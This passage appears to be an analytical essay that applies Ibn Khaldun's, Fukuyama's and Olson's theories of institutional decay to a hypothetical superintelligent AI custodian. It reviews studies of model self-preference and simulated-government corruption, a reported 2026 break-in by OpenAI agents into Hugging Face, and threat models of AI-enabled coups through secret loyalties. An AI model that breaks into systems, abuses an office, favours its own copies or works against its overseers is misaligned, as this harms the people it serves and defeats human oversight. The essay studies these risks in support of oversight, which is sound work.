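Accounts of the model also disagree on why cohesion fades in the interior. *Model 12* attributes the decline to free riders, who do better than cooperators. Computational Model Library's *Replica of Turchin's (2003) Metaethnic Frontier model* attributes it to internal conflict far from the frontier, and Turchin's later work attributes it to competition within an oversized elite. All three explanations would fit the same equation, but they would not all apply to a machine, because copies that want nothing for themselves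 have no motive to free ride.

In *Mathematical Model of Interaction between Civilization Center and Tribal Periphery*, Korotayev, Grinin and Grinin (2022) accidentally modelled the custodian's situation. In their simulation, a civilised core slowly conquers the tribes around it, but its cohesion falls to zero shortly before the conquest is complete. The tribes counterattack, the core's cohesion surges back, and it finishes the conquest faster than before. The researchers think this scenario is quite probable but add that it never seems to have happened in real history. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so the theory has never been tested on the case that matters most for a singleton.

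### Would the copies need an enemy?

Most of the causes of decay that Ibn Khaldun describes don't apply to a superintelligent custodian. Its copies don't grow up in comfort and forget the founders, they don't need rising pay to cover luxuries, and they have no cousins with rival claims to the throne. The exception is the loss of an outside threat. If any group of agents cooperates only while somebody threatens it, a custodian without rivals will break up.

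Wolf Tivy argues for this conclusion in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*. His argument runs as follows.

1. Minds and states unite only to pursue narrow aims against outside resistance, and they fall back into division when the resistance ends.
2. A power that runs a planet has to divide its work among sub-agents. It also has to try out rival strategies on a large scale, because some questions, such as whether to build on industrial machinery or on self-replicating nanotechnology, can't be settled by thought alone.
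3. These divisions compete for space and resources. Even if they agree on ultimate values, their practical incentives conflict, as those of armies, intelligence agencies and cities do.
4. A central ruler can't manage the conflict indefinitely. Either the parts learn to evade the ruler, or the ruler takes on so much of the conflict that it loses its own coherence.
5. Since no outside enemy forces the parts to cooperate, each of them seeks independence from the others. They sometimes go to war, and war destroys every value that doesn't help to win it.

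According to the reply, a threat unites human beings by aligning their interests. A soldier wants to live, keep his land and see his children prosper, and his neighbours want the same for themselves. When an invader threatens to take everything from all of them, their interests coincide until he leaves. Copies that want only for humanity to be safe have the same interest in peacetime as in war, so they have no separate interests for a threat to unite.

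This works only if the shared goal is impersonal. Two exact copies of a mind that wants "my own survival" have identical goals in one sense, but each would sacrifice the other to save itself. The goal has to be "humanity is safe", and no copy can care whether it is the one that provides the safety.

Tivy knows that AI researchers hoped to guarantee cooperation by mathematics. Two agents that can read each other's code might each prove that the other will cooperate. He thinks this hope ran into the limits that Gödel, Löb and others found in systems that reason about themselves, and that the failure of the research programme suggests the obstacle is fundamental. In this particular case, however, Löb's theorem helps. Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that cooperate exactly when they can prove that the other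 program will cooperate. Let $C$ mean "both programs cooperate" and $\Box C$ mean "there is a proof of $C$". If such a proof exists, each program finds it and cooperates, so

$$\Box C \rightarrow C$$

Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this implication can also prove $C$. Both programs therefore cooperate, without threats or a shared goal. The limits that Tivy mentions are a more serious problem when an agent wants to trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, because no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. They matter more for upgrades than for copies of the same version. Still, these were tiny programs, and nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network by reading its parameters.

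Copies with the same goal could still fight each other. Suppose one copy believes that another's plan would kill $D$ people, that a conflict between them would kill $K$ people whoever won, and that it would win with probability $p$. Counting only lives, it will fight if $pD > K$. If it had an even chance of winning a conflict that would kill ten million people, it would give way over a plan it expected to kill one million, since fighting would save only half a million on average. It would fight over a plan it expected to kill everyone. Copies with the same goal would therefore not go to war over territory or budgets, but they might if one became convinced that another had drifted from that goal. The chance of such a war depends on how well they can check each other, and an agreed procedure such as a vote would help only if the copies trusted the voters.

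Most of Tivy's argument depends on his third step, the claim that practical incentives conflict. In a ministry those incentives come from the officials, whose careers depend on its budget. Sub-agents would need similar incentives, which the custodian could create by accident if it gave more computing power to those that met their local targets, or trained new ones on the records of the most successful. Any tendency to put the local target first would then spread, whatever the sub-agents originally wanted. A similar process can happen in the human body. Its cells carry nearly the same genes and cooperate for decades, in peaceful lives as well as dangerous ones, but cancer begins when some cells mutate and the faster-growing ones outnumber the rest.

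The body is an imperfect counterexample to Tivy, because its defences against cancer evolved through competition between organisms over a very long time. A singleton would have no rivals to weed out badly unified versions of it, so its designers would have to get the defences right without that help. Even so, the argument for inevitable fragmentation rests on humans and human institutions, all of which had private interests. It gives good reason to expect a custodian to split if its sub-agents acquire such interests, but little reason to expect this otherwise.

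### People behind walls

The mechanism applies almost unchanged to a society protected by a superintelligent custodian. Ibn Khaldun wrote that townspeople hand their defence to a ruler and a militia, trust in their walls and stop carrying weapons, and that after some generations dependence becomes part of their character. When they travel in the desert with nomads, they can't find the watering places on their own. He was describing a loss of skill and a loss of courage, and one may occur without the other.

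Researchers have begun to measure the loss of skill in people who work with AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors there then performed some examinations with the system and some without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

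Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as workload. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have declined further or recovered. But if AI caused even half of the drop, unaided performance can slip within months in people with long experience, much faster than Ibn Khaldun's forty years.

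Those doctors had once had the skill, like the second generation of a dynasty. People who grew up under a custodian would resemble the third, which never had it. The nearest evidence for them is a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in an exam without the chatbot. A second version of the chatbot gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. Students who used it scored 127% higher than students without AI in practice and about the same in the exam.

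The effect therefore depends on what the helper does as well as how much it helps. Ibn Khaldun similarly thought that laws enforced by punishment destroy courage and that strict schooling weakens it, but that the first Muslims obeyed religious law without becoming timid because the restraint came from within themselves. A custodian that removed every danger before anyone noticed it would be closer to the ordinary chatbot, while one that left people some real responsibility for their own defence would be closer to the tutor, although it might have to accept some deaths it could have prevented. Neither study measured courage, so they leave that half of his claim untested.

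A society protected by a superintelligent custodian must keep the ability to judge whether the custodian still does its job. Losing the ability to defend itself matters less. If the custodian never fails, the society perhaps loses some dignity but stays safe, much as few city dwellers today can find water in a desert and most are not harmed by this. But human overseers come from the protected society and learn what it is able to teach them, so they may lose the ability to judge the custodian too.

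Human oversight of a superintelligent custodian could fail by the third generation, much as a dynasty does in Ibn Khaldun's account. The founding overseers would remember the dangers that led them to build the custodian, and they could analyse a pandemic or a weapons programme without its help. Their successors would learn from them directly. The third generation might hold the same hearings and sign the same certificates without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Balássy and Sziládi (2026), in *Ibn Khaldún és a hatalom ciklikus természete*, a study in legal theory, find the same pattern in Ibn Khaldun's account of states, where law and institutions first preserve a dynasty's power and later conceal that its social basis has weakened.

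Ibn Khaldun also thought that an old dynasty could survive without solidarity. After enough generations of obedience, its subjects can't imagine anything else and would oppose anyone who thought of rebelling. The dynasty is then safer from revolt than ever, although its strength keeps dwindling. Under a custodian, the same habit of obedience would protect the system equally well whether it was sound or corrupted.

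Records could slow the loss of skill, and overseers could practise on problems that the custodian had no part in solving. But after two or three generations, nobody would be left who had done the work without the custodian. The custodian would then be the best available teacher, and overseers would learn from it how to judge it.

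## Fukuyama's repatrimonialization and favouritism toward kin and clients

Overseers who could still judge the custodian might use their position to benefit their families instead. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks every state is prone to this. He calls it *repatrimonialization*, the return of family and personal ties as the basis for holding office in a state that once filled offices impersonally.

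### Why favouritism comes back

Fukuyama (2014), in *Political Order and Political Decay*, traces favouritism to two habits that humans share with other animals. Through *kin selection*, animals help relatives in proportion to the genes they share. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed this as an inequality. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$rB > C$$

Here $r$ is the share of genes the two have in common by descent, $B$ is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and $C$ is the number the helper gives up. For a full brother $r$ is 1/2, so selection favours giving up one offspring if the brother gains more than two. A first cousin has to gain more than eight. Through *reciprocal altruism*, unrelated individuals exchange favours and become friends. Fukuyama holds that people favour kin and friends without being taught to, and that they return to both habits whenever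 the institutions that reward other behaviour break down.

Fukuyama takes the word "patrimonial" from the sociologist Max Weber. In a patrimonial state, the ruler treats the country as personal property and runs it through his household and friends. In a modern state, officials get their posts through merit or education, and citizens don't need personal connections to be treated fairly.

*The Origins of Political Order* (Fukuyama, 2011) shows that a formal constitution does little by itself. Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands began independence in the 1970s with British-style parliaments, but most voters supported the "Big Man" of their kin group, a leader who had earned his position by handing out pigs and shell money. Once elected, he handed out public revenue in the same way. His kin regarded this as a Big Man's duty, though foreigners considered it corruption.

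In a state that has achieved impersonal office, the decay runs roughly as follows.

1. An office brings its holder income, status or protection.
2. The holder wants the same for his children and has more say over appointments than outsiders do.
3. He and his colleagues win an exception for their families, and the exception becomes a custom.
4. Birth now decides who holds the office, so able outsiders stay out and the office does its work less well.

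The exception need not be a law. Fukuyama describes American elites who pass on their advantages through favoured access to elite institutions, and he treats capture by lobbyists as a related problem. His other source of decay is rigidity, the failure of institutions to adjust when circumstances change, which can occur without favouritism.

Fukuyama says he relied almost entirely on secondary sources and probably made mistakes. His histories are good evidence that favouritism has returned in very different societies. We can't use them to estimate how fast it returns, because he did not sample states at random or measure the share of offices that families held.

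### Soldiers taken from their families

Fukuyama describes how Arab and Ottoman rulers tried to prevent favouritism toward kin by recruiting servants who had no families to favour. They took non-Muslim boys from their parents and raised them as soldiers and administrators, loyal to the ruler and without ties to the surrounding society.

The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt from 1250 to 1517, were the most successful of these soldiers. Slave traders brought boys to Cairo from the steppe and later from the Caucasus. The boys converted to Islam, trained for years in barracks and received their freedom as cavalrymen. In 1260 the Mamluks defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. Their sons, who were born free and Muslim, could not normally join the elite regiments, so each generation of the ruling class had to come from abroad.

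The Mamluks found ways around this rule. They could not leave their land revenues to their children, but they could put property into a religious foundation and name their descendants as its paid administrators. Descendants of the sultan Qalawun held the throne for most of a century, and in the 1350s one of them gave high commands to the sons of Mamluks. Even a Mamluk without relatives felt bound to the master who had bought and freed him, and to the comrades who had served the same master. A new sultan therefore tended to push out his predecessor's men and promote his own.

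The Ottoman sultans recruited their infantry, the janissaries, through a levy of Christian boys, mostly from the Balkans. Janissaries were not supposed to marry while they served. The sultans relaxed this rule during the sixteenth century, and by its end the sons of janissaries were joining the corps, as were other Muslims who had never gone through the levy. The corps grew from about 13,000 men in the 1560s to nearly 40,000 in 1609. Many members worked as craftsmen or shopkeepers, and some sold the certificates that entitled them to pay. In 1622 the janissaries overthrew Osman II, whom they suspected of planning a new army to replace them, and the rebels killed him. Mahmud II destroyed the corps with artillery in 1826.

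Inheritance was only one of the problems. The Ottomans needed more men with muskets for their wars against the Habsburgs, which explains part of the janissary corps's growth, and many historians now doubt that the empire was simply in decline after 1600. The Black Death cut the Mamluks' revenues, and Fukuyama blames institutional inertia for their slowness to adopt firearms, which their Ottoman conquerors already used. Still, the janissaries are strong evidence that a ban on family ties lasts only as long as someone stronger than the servants enforces it, and that a corps able to overthrow the ruler can also change its own terms of service.

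### A servant with no relatives at all

An AI looks like the servant these rulers wanted. It has no parents, marries nobody and leaves no children, so the rule that failed with the janissaries would need no enforcement. Its copies are closer to each other than any relatives, and setting $r = 1$ in Hamilton's inequality would imply that one copy should sacrifice itself whenever another would gain more than the first lost. But the inequality describes what natural selection favours over many generations, not what an agent wants, and designers need not give a custodian any wish to see its copies flourish. Exchanging favours also requires parties with separate interests, and copies that share one impersonal goal would not have them unless training gave them local targets.

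The table sets out what Fukuyama's mechanism needs and where each input might remain.

| Input | The custodian and its copies | Human overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives or friends to favour | None at the start, though a group label or a shared style might play the same part | Present |
| A post worth passing on | Absent unless sub-agents come to want resources or tasks for themselves | Present, and unusually valuable |
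| Discretion over who gets the post | Present when the custodian picks sub-agents or weighs advice | Present unless the founders restrict it |
| Nobody outside to restore open selection | Present, since the custodian has no equal | Present unless the custodian intervenes |

Having no relatives also doesn't determine whom a servant serves. The Mamluks' masters wanted men loyal to themselves, and a perfectly obedient soldier without a family suits a ruler who treats the state as his household. An AI could make government more patrimonial than it has ever been if it obeyed a person, or less if it obeyed the law.

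### Do language models prefer their own kind?

The best-known evidence of favouritism by machines comes from *AI-AI Bias* by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), published in revised form in PNAS in 2025. They adapted a method economists use to detect discrimination, in which employers receive identical job applications under different names. For each product, scientific paper or film, they had one description written by a human and others written by language models. They then showed a model one description of each kind, in both orders, and asked it to choose, for instance by recommending one of two products to a client.

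The models were choosing between the things described, so a model that regularly picks the product with the machine-written advertisement is treating the style as evidence about the product. To check whether the style really was better evidence, the researchers asked human assistants to make the same choices without knowing who had written each description.

The published experiment used 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries, and five models served as both writers and choosers. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while the human judges chose them 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for the models and 29% for the humans. The result for papers is harder to interpret because, in the 2024 version, the human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may simply have written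 better ones. The human judges were a small group of research assistants, not real customers.

A preference for machine-written text is not yet a preference for one's own kin. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two by reanalysing 21,828 choices from the published experiment. Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of cases in which model $j$ chose the text of model $i$ over the human text. He fitted

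$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ measures how attractive writer $i$'s text is to every chooser, $b_j$ measures how much chooser $j$ likes model text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The term in brackets equals 1 when a model is judging its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the premium for one's own writing. With five writers and five choosers, it equals the average of the five cases of self-judgement minus the average of the other twenty.

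On products those averages were 0.788 and 0.775, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. It was −1.0 points on papers, 5.4 on films and 1.9 when Żatuchin pooled all three. He then reassigned the choosers' identities in all 120 possible ways and found a premium at least as large as the pooled one in 17 of them, which gives p = 0.14. So there is no detectable favouritism toward a model's own text in these data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only pair from one company, did not favour each other either.

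The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one below 3 or 4. A premium that small could matter if it acted repeatedly. Suppose a judge picked sub-agents of its own lineage over equally good rivals 54% of the time, and the custodian multiplied the two lineages in proportion to these choices. The favoured lineage would outnumber the other by about 120 to 1 after 30 rounds. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he says readers should weigh his analysis with that in mind. The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

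Other studies he reviews give mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own and nine marked their own down. Awuni and colleagues, who never let a judge score its own answers, found that judges raised the scores of models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Wataoka and colleagues suggest this is partly because judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

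Loyalty would lead a custodian's copies to shield each other's mistakes, while a shared taste for model prose would lead them to undervalue what humans told them, even if they had no favourites among themselves. If a human-written warning had to beat an equally good model-written report at three successive stages, and the copy judging each stage chose the model's text 77% of the time, the warning would get through about once in 82 attempts. A vote among copies would not help, because they would all have the same taste. People could ask a model to write their warnings, and Laurito and colleagues expect applicants in a market to face this kind of pressure. But overseers who relied on the custodian or a similar system to draft all their criticism of it would struggle to notice what the drafts left out.

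### Trust that follows a label

Models do show something closer to group loyalty when they receive a group identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In one test, a model had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On its public website, GPT-4o gave itself the flattering pairings in 90% of cases against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the programming interface, which did not state the model's name, the preference disappeared (51% and 53%).

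The researchers then added one line to the model's instructions. When the line correctly identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the preference returned. When it falsely identified the model as Gemini, GPT-4o gave Gemini nearly all the good words. The models favoured whichever identity the prompt assigned, along with the associated company and chief executive. Unlike a human family tie, the identity behind this favouritism could be changed with one sentence.

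Labels also affect whom models believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even meaningless labels, such as Group Blue and Group Green, had an effect. Labels had a much larger effect on people in a comparable 1990 experiment, where the rates were 32% without labels, 58% for their own group and 8% for another.

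In human experiments, one person who gives the right answer makes it much easier for others to resist a wrong majority. Soffer and colleagues added such a dissenter. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, more often than with no dissenter. If a custodian's copies behaved like this, a human overseer who correctly contradicted them could strengthen their mistake. The effect was weakest when the groups were AI systems and humans, and asking the models to reason before answering, as a superintelligent custodian presumably would, removed most of the group effects.

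Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *Truth or Tribe* by giving agents detailed personal descriptions. Agents that had answered a question correctly on their own were more likely to switch to a wrong answer when it came from a peer whose description resembled theirs. Hiding the descriptions nearly eliminated this bias. Of the three prompt-based remedies they tried, telling agents to judge arguments only on their merits worked best.

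A copy of the custodian that weighs advice should therefore see the evidence but not who sent it, like an examiner who marks papers without names. Auditors would still need to know who sent it, because they can trace a corrupted copy only through a record of who said what. The custodian would have to keep that record and withhold it from the copies that make decisions.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would sacrifice part of its own task to benefit another model, as an official does when he hires an unfit nephew. An incident in 2026 came closer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soffer and colleagues report from the investigations that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on each other to conform to group norms, which included dying bravely for the collective. Those agents were not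 an aligned custodian, but they formed a group with its own norms despite having no relatives.

### Corruption in simulated governments

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tests the effect of holding office more directly, using simulated governments in which a language model played each institution, such as the treasury or the parliament. Each agent had a role, objectives and powers. At every step, it read the state of the world and recent events and wrote what it would do. A separate program, the game master, then worked out the consequences.

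The researchers used three constitutions. The "communist" one had 21 agents and concentrated power in the executive. The "socialist" one had 23 agents, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a mixed economy. The "US federal" one had 28 agents, divided among separate branches. These names label simplified templates and do not describe real countries.

A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged 28,112 transcript segments against a list of 14 kinds of malpractice. The researchers counted a run as showing "core corruption" if at least one segment clearly contained any of eight kinds, including bribery, embezzlement and favouritism toward family or friends. The table shows the share of runs with core corruption for three of the six models.

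| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government affects corruption more than the choice of model does, unless a model fails everywhere. They found that simple safeguards, such as a charter forbidding bribes and collusion, helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures.

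The evidence for their conclusion about structure is thin. Each figure in the table comes from 8 to 12 runs, and zero cases in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 31%. The worst constitution also differs between the two better-behaved models, and under the communist template the two models are 65 points apart, as large as any gap between constitutions. A government with more agents may simply produce more text in which a single bad segment can appear.

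The judge was reasonably accurate. On 200 random segments, the majority view of human raters agreed with 82% of its corruption flags, and it found 74% of the segments the humans flagged. However, its instructions include a report that fuel smugglers were paying off transport officers as an example of bribery. The judge may therefore have counted some runs as corrupt when an agent only described corruption in the simulated world.

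Even with that caution, the study weakens the idea that agents without families will not abuse their office. The agents had learned from human writing how officials behave, and they had institutions of their own to advance. The rubric counts political advantage and status as private benefits, so an agent could count as corrupt without wanting money for anyone. A custodian that set up sub-agents as ministries, each with its own objectives, would recreate those conditions. Its sub-agents might handle them much better than small models from 2025 and 2026 did, but the founders could avoid relying on that by giving every sub-agent the whole mandate instead of a department's share.

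### Loyalty to a person instead of an office

The people around the custodian can favour their own kin and clients. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why AI could make this favouritism more dangerous. AI soldiers that never defect would protect a sound custodian from a coup, but they could also carry one out for a person they obeyed. The paper identifies three ways someone could gain that kind of power.

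- A head of state or company could openly replace people with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Someone involved in building AI systems could give them secret loyalties, which testers might not find and which the systems could pass on when they helped to build their successors.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

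Suppose the chair of the custodian's board loses a lawful vote and refuses to leave. A custodian loyal to her personally would keep following her instructions, while one loyal to her office would follow her successor. The Mamluks were personally loyal to the masters who had freed them, which is why each sultan wanted his own men. If we assume the custodian started out aligned, it had no secret loyalty then, but somebody could still add one during an upgrade.

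Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that specify how their AI systems behave, audit the systems for secret loyalties, protect them against tampering by insiders, and be open about what they can do. They recommend that governments supervise the most advanced projects, forbid partisan use of official AI, buy military AI from several suppliers, and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

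Most of these carry over to a custodian, but using several suppliers does not carry over well. It protects a government because one supplier's systems can resist another's, whereas a custodian by definition has no rival strong enough to resist it. The founders could build the custodian's supervisors from a different base model to guard against inherited traits, which would also make it harder for one insider to corrupt everything. But this would not create a force able to resist the custodian.

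The rule against control by a single person carries over to the custodian as a requirement for several signatures, and repatrimonialization can defeat it. Suppose ten overseers supervise the custodian and any change to its mandate needs seven votes. If four of them belong to one family, the family can block every change, including one that would remove its members, and it needs only three allies to rewrite the mandate. A custodian loyal to the office would obey the overseers' votes. Its goals would be intact and its copies would agree, so the decay would lie entirely in who held the seats.

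### Keeping the seats open

Seats on such a board would be the most valuable offices in the world, so families would have every reason to hold on to them. Suppose that in each generation a fraction $e$ of the open seats becomes hereditary in practice, and reformers return a fraction $r$ of the hereditary seats to open competition. The hereditary share eventually settles at

$$H = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

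If 5% of open seats become hereditary in each generation and reformers recover 20% of the hereditary ones, a fifth of the seats end up in family hands. If they recover only 1%, five-sixths do. If they recover none, families hold more than half after 14 generations and eventually nearly all. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that even a small loss in each generation can give families most of the seats if nothing reverses it.

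For much of history, war reversed repatrimonialization. Fukuyama argues that centuries of military competition drove Chinese rulers to recruit by merit, and that the same pressure later built centralised states in Europe. A ruler who put incompetent cousins in charge of his armies risked defeat by a neighbour who didn't. A custodian that prevents war would remove this penalty for favouritism from every government under its protection and from its own board.

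Forces other than war have also broken up family power. Fukuyama credits the medieval Catholic church, which changed inheritance rules in ways that made it harder for kin groups to keep property together. He says extended kinship among the Germanic peoples dissolved within a generation or two of their conversion. Rules can therefore break up family power in peacetime if an institution outside the families enforces them.

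The custodian is the obvious candidate to enforce safeguards against favouritism in appointments to its board. It has no relatives to favour, and it could examine candidates impartially, as the Chinese civil service examinations were meant to do. But it would then be choosing its own overseers, and even an honest examiner might prefer people who reason and write as it does. It could instead refuse to recognise appointments that broke a rule against relatives. That is safer, because the founders can write such a rule precisely, but two families could get around it by appointing each other's children. To stop that, the custodian would need the discretion to decide that a lawful appointment was corrupt, which would give it the power to dismiss its own overseers.

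A lottery among qualified citizens would avoid some of this favouritism because selection would be random. But someone would still have to decide who was qualified, and wealthy families would prepare their children for whatever test that person chose.

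## Olson's distributional coalitions

Industries, professions and trade unions, like families, can turn a sound institution to private use. They do it by winning tariffs, licences or subsidies that cost everyone else more than their members gain. The economist Mancur Olson (1932–1998) argued that such groups slowly accumulate in countries at peace. He called them *distributional coalitions*, meaning organised groups that seek a larger share of existing wealth without adding to it.

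### Why some groups organise and others do not

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together. Political scientists had assumed they would. A tax cut or a higher price benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member would prefer to leave the work of winning it to others.

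Let $V_g$ be the group's total gain, $C$ the cost of obtaining it, and $F_i$ the fraction of the gain that goes to member $i$. That member receives $F_iV_g$, so he profits even if he pays the whole cost himself when

$$F_i > \frac{C}{V_g}$$

Olson's own example was a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. Suppose the rebate is worth $2 million in total to the owners in a town and the campaign costs $100,000. That is 5% of the rebate, so anyone who owns more than 5% of the property has reason to pay for the whole campaign. The table shows what happens if the owners hold equal shares.

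| Number of owners | Gain to each | Would one owner pay for everything? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| 10 | $200,000 | Yes |
| 50 | $40,000 | No |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | No |

Fifty owners might still meet and agree to pay $2,000 each. A thousand owners would need to pay only $100 each, but one person's $100 would almost never decide the outcome, so each owner has a reason to keep it. If a factory owns 10% of the property and a thousand households own the rest, the factory pays for the campaign and the households get $1.8 million without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

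The table holds the total gain fixed, which exaggerates the importance of the number of members. If new owners bring new property under the rebate, $V_g$ grows and each existing owner gains as much as before, so his reason to act is unchanged. The size of the largest single stake relative to the cost of acting matters more than the number of members.

Large groups can organise if they find *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions, for example, have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations deduct their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay, and doctors' associations offer certification and referrals. Olson (2008), in his economics dictionary entry *collective action*, pointed out that consumers and the unemployed have no similar incentives, and that no major country has an organisation that most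 consumers belong to and that works mainly for them.

### From lobbying to stagnation

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson applied this logic to whole countries. Groups need leaders, time to bargain and, if they are large, a workable selective incentive, so they form slowly, and the small and well-placed ones form first. The longer a country avoids revolution and defeat in war, the more such groups it has.

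Olson also explained why these groups would rather redistribute wealth than create it. A group that campaigns for faster growth bears the full cost of the campaign and shares the benefit with the whole country. If it campaigns for a privilege, it keeps the benefit and shares the damage. Suppose the group earns a fraction $s$ of national income and can win a transfer $R$ that shrinks national income by $C$. (Here $C$ is the damage to the country, not the cost of the campaign.) In the notation of McLaughlin and Wong (2024), in *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, the group gains as long as

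$$R > sC$$

A group with 1% of national income would accept a $10 million transfer even if it cost the country $900 million, because its own share of the loss would be $9 million. A group with a third of national income would refuse the same transfer if it cost the country more than $30 million. Olson therefore thought that *encompassing* organisations, which represent a large part of society, do much less harm than narrow ones.

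The damage accumulates because each group decides separately. If fifty groups each have 1% of national income, and each wins $10 million at a cost to the country of $50 million, national income falls by $2.5 billion. Each group's share of that loss is $25 million, more than it won. Yet no group gives up its privilege, because it would lose $10 million and recover only $500,000.

Distributional coalitions also slow adaptation. They defend the methods their members already use, keep newcomers out of the market, and take a long time to decide anything because they must consult their members. Olson named the combined effect *institutional sclerosis*. He thought that war, occupation or totalitarian rule could end it by destroying the groups, and that growth would be fastest in a country that had recently suffered an upheaval and expected stability to follow.

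### Germany, Japan and Britain

Post-war growth rates fit this theory well. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, output per person grew between 1950 and 1973 by about 8% a year in Japan and 5% in West Germany, but only about 2.4% in Britain. Olson attributed the difference to interest groups. Japan and Germany had lost theirs because of the war, while Britain, which had not been invaded or had a revolution for centuries, had kept its own.

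Japan and West Germany may also have grown fast because they were poor in 1950 compared with the United States, and a poor country with skilled workers can grow quickly by copying methods that already exist elsewhere. This would explain why growth slowed once the gap had closed, which Olson attributed to new groups.

Unger and van Waarden (1999), in *Interest associations and economic growth*, used data on business associations in nine countries to check whether the war had destroyed the groups. In 1985 the average West German association was 67 years old and the average British one 58, although Olson's account requires the German ones to be much younger. Part of this result comes from including the years of any direct predecessor in an association's age. An association that the Nazis dissolved and its members refounded after 1945 therefore counts as old, even if it had lost most of its influence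 in between.

Their other findings are harder to reconcile with Olson's theory. The Nazis replaced voluntary associations with a more extensive compulsory system, and many post-war associations grew out of one or the other. Democratic governments at war encouraged industries to form associations through which the state could direct production. Canadian businesses founded 61 national trade associations in 1940–44, compared with 37 in the previous five years.

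Stable countries did not keep adding groups either. Mergers cut the number of British trade unions by about three quarters between the peak in 1920 and 1985, and the average union grew from 1,341 members in the 1890s to nearly 27,000. This contradicts Olson's prediction that the number of groups would grow, but not his inequality, since mergers raise $s$. By his reasoning, the larger unions should have done less harm.

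### American states by age

Olson and his colleague Kwang Choi also compared American states, which share a currency, a language and a federal government. They measured each state's age from its admission to the union. For the former Confederate states they used the end of the Civil War instead, assuming that defeat had broken up those states' interest groups. Older states had more labor union members, and their incomes grew more slowly between 1946 and 1978.

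Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, repeated the comparison with data for the whole twentieth century. They found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly, other things being equal, and younger states typically had larger governments, the opposite of what one might expect from Olson's theory. Catching up may again explain the original result, since the South was poor in 1946 and Olson's dating rule counted its states as young.

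Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than fifty works that tested the theory and concluded that they generally supported it, "but certainly not universally". According to McLaughlin and Wong, 57% of the 28 statistical studies he surveyed supported Olson, 18% gave mixed results and 25% gave no support. Most of the tests compare the same rich countries or the same fifty states, so the count is weaker evidence than 28 independent studies would be. Heckelman also notes that few researchers directly tested whether stable societies accumulate groups, which is the step that matters most here. Most tested the relationship between stability and growth instead.

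That step has a rival explanation too. Bischoff (2003), in *Determinants of the increase in the number of interest groups*, argues that groups may multiply because an economy develops, not because its politics stay calm. A rich economy has more trades, and so more trade associations. Zimmermann and Horgos (2008), in *Interest Groups and Economic Performance*, studied one country instead of comparing several. Using Germany's official list of lobbies from 1973 to 2006, they found that the number of groups had an important effect on the country's economic performance. However, much else changed in Germany over those years, including reunification.

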